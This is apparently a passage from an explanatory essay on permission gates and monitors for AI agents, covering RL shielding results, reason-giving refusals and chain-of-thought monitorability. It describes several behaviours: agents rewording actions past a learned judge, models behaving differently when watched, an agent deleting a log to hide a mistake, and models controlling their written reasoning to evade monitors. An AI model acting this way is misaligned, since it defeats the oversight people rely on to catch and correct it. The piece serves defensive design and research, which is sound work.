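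A gate logs only the calls that reach it. In the guardscope tests, some actions took effect without any decision by the permission check, and the researchers found them because a separate kernel sensor was also recording.

### What the agent learns from the filter

An agent that never finds out about an override learns only which proposals lead to good results. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared such agents with others whose "informed" shield gave a reward of −100 for each blocked action. The informed agents updated their estimates for blocked actions as well as executed ones. All the shielded agents outperformed the unshielded one during training. But agents trained without feedback about unsafe actions had not learned the safety rules. When the researchers removed the shield, these agents performed worse and broke more rules than agents that had never had one.

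A visible mask shows the agent which actions are currently allowed, so the agent can plan around the restriction. It doesn't show what the blocked actions would have done or which rule blocked them. A penalty is evidence against one action in one state, but a neural network may generalize too widely from it, as Zabounidis and colleagues showed.

A refusal that comes with a reason can teach an agent a rule that applies in other situations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that crosses a bridge and ignores a person drowning below. A judge tells the robot that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them", which it can use wherever it recognises that someone is in the water. Further feedback can teach it which duty comes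 first when two conflict. The robot stores these rules in a separate reasoning unit, and in the prototype a simple program acted as the judge. A language model can use a reason within the same task without such a unit, which helps to explain why agents completed more tasks when gates gave them feedback.

Explaining why an action was blocked can also help an agent get past a weak filter. If an exact shield covers every route to the harm, knowing its rules doesn't help the agent break them, but a learned judge has blind spots, and the agent may learn from each explanation what to reword. Developers could reasonably give full reasons when a fixed rule blocks an action and shorter ones when a model does.

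An agent's knowledge of the filter can also affect test results. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Good behaviour under a filter the agent knows about is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave without one.

### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

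Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A judge can read this text along with the proposed call. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a rare opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. An agent may make the same call to delete a log file because the disk is full or because the file records a mistake it wants to hide, and the judge may be able to tell which only by reading the reasoning.

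The agent's explanations can mislead the judge, so Anthropic removes them before auto mode's classifier sees a call. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' reasoning and expects this to become harder.

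AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of new models before release. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected. But AISI still considers monitoring useful, and 凤凰网 notes that the models controlled their reasoning because the testers told them to, and that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

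One compromise is to let the gate use the agent's reasoning to refuse a call but never to approve one. If the agent writes that it plans to hide a change from the user, the gate refuses the call. If it writes that the user has agreed, the gate still checks the user's own messages for that agreement. This stops a persuasive explanation from getting a call approved, but it may cause more false alarms, because an agent can mention a dangerous option only to reject it.

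Developers can also store the reasoning for investigators without showing it to the judge. Investigators have time to compare it with the tool results and the call's effects, while the gate has to decide before the call runs.
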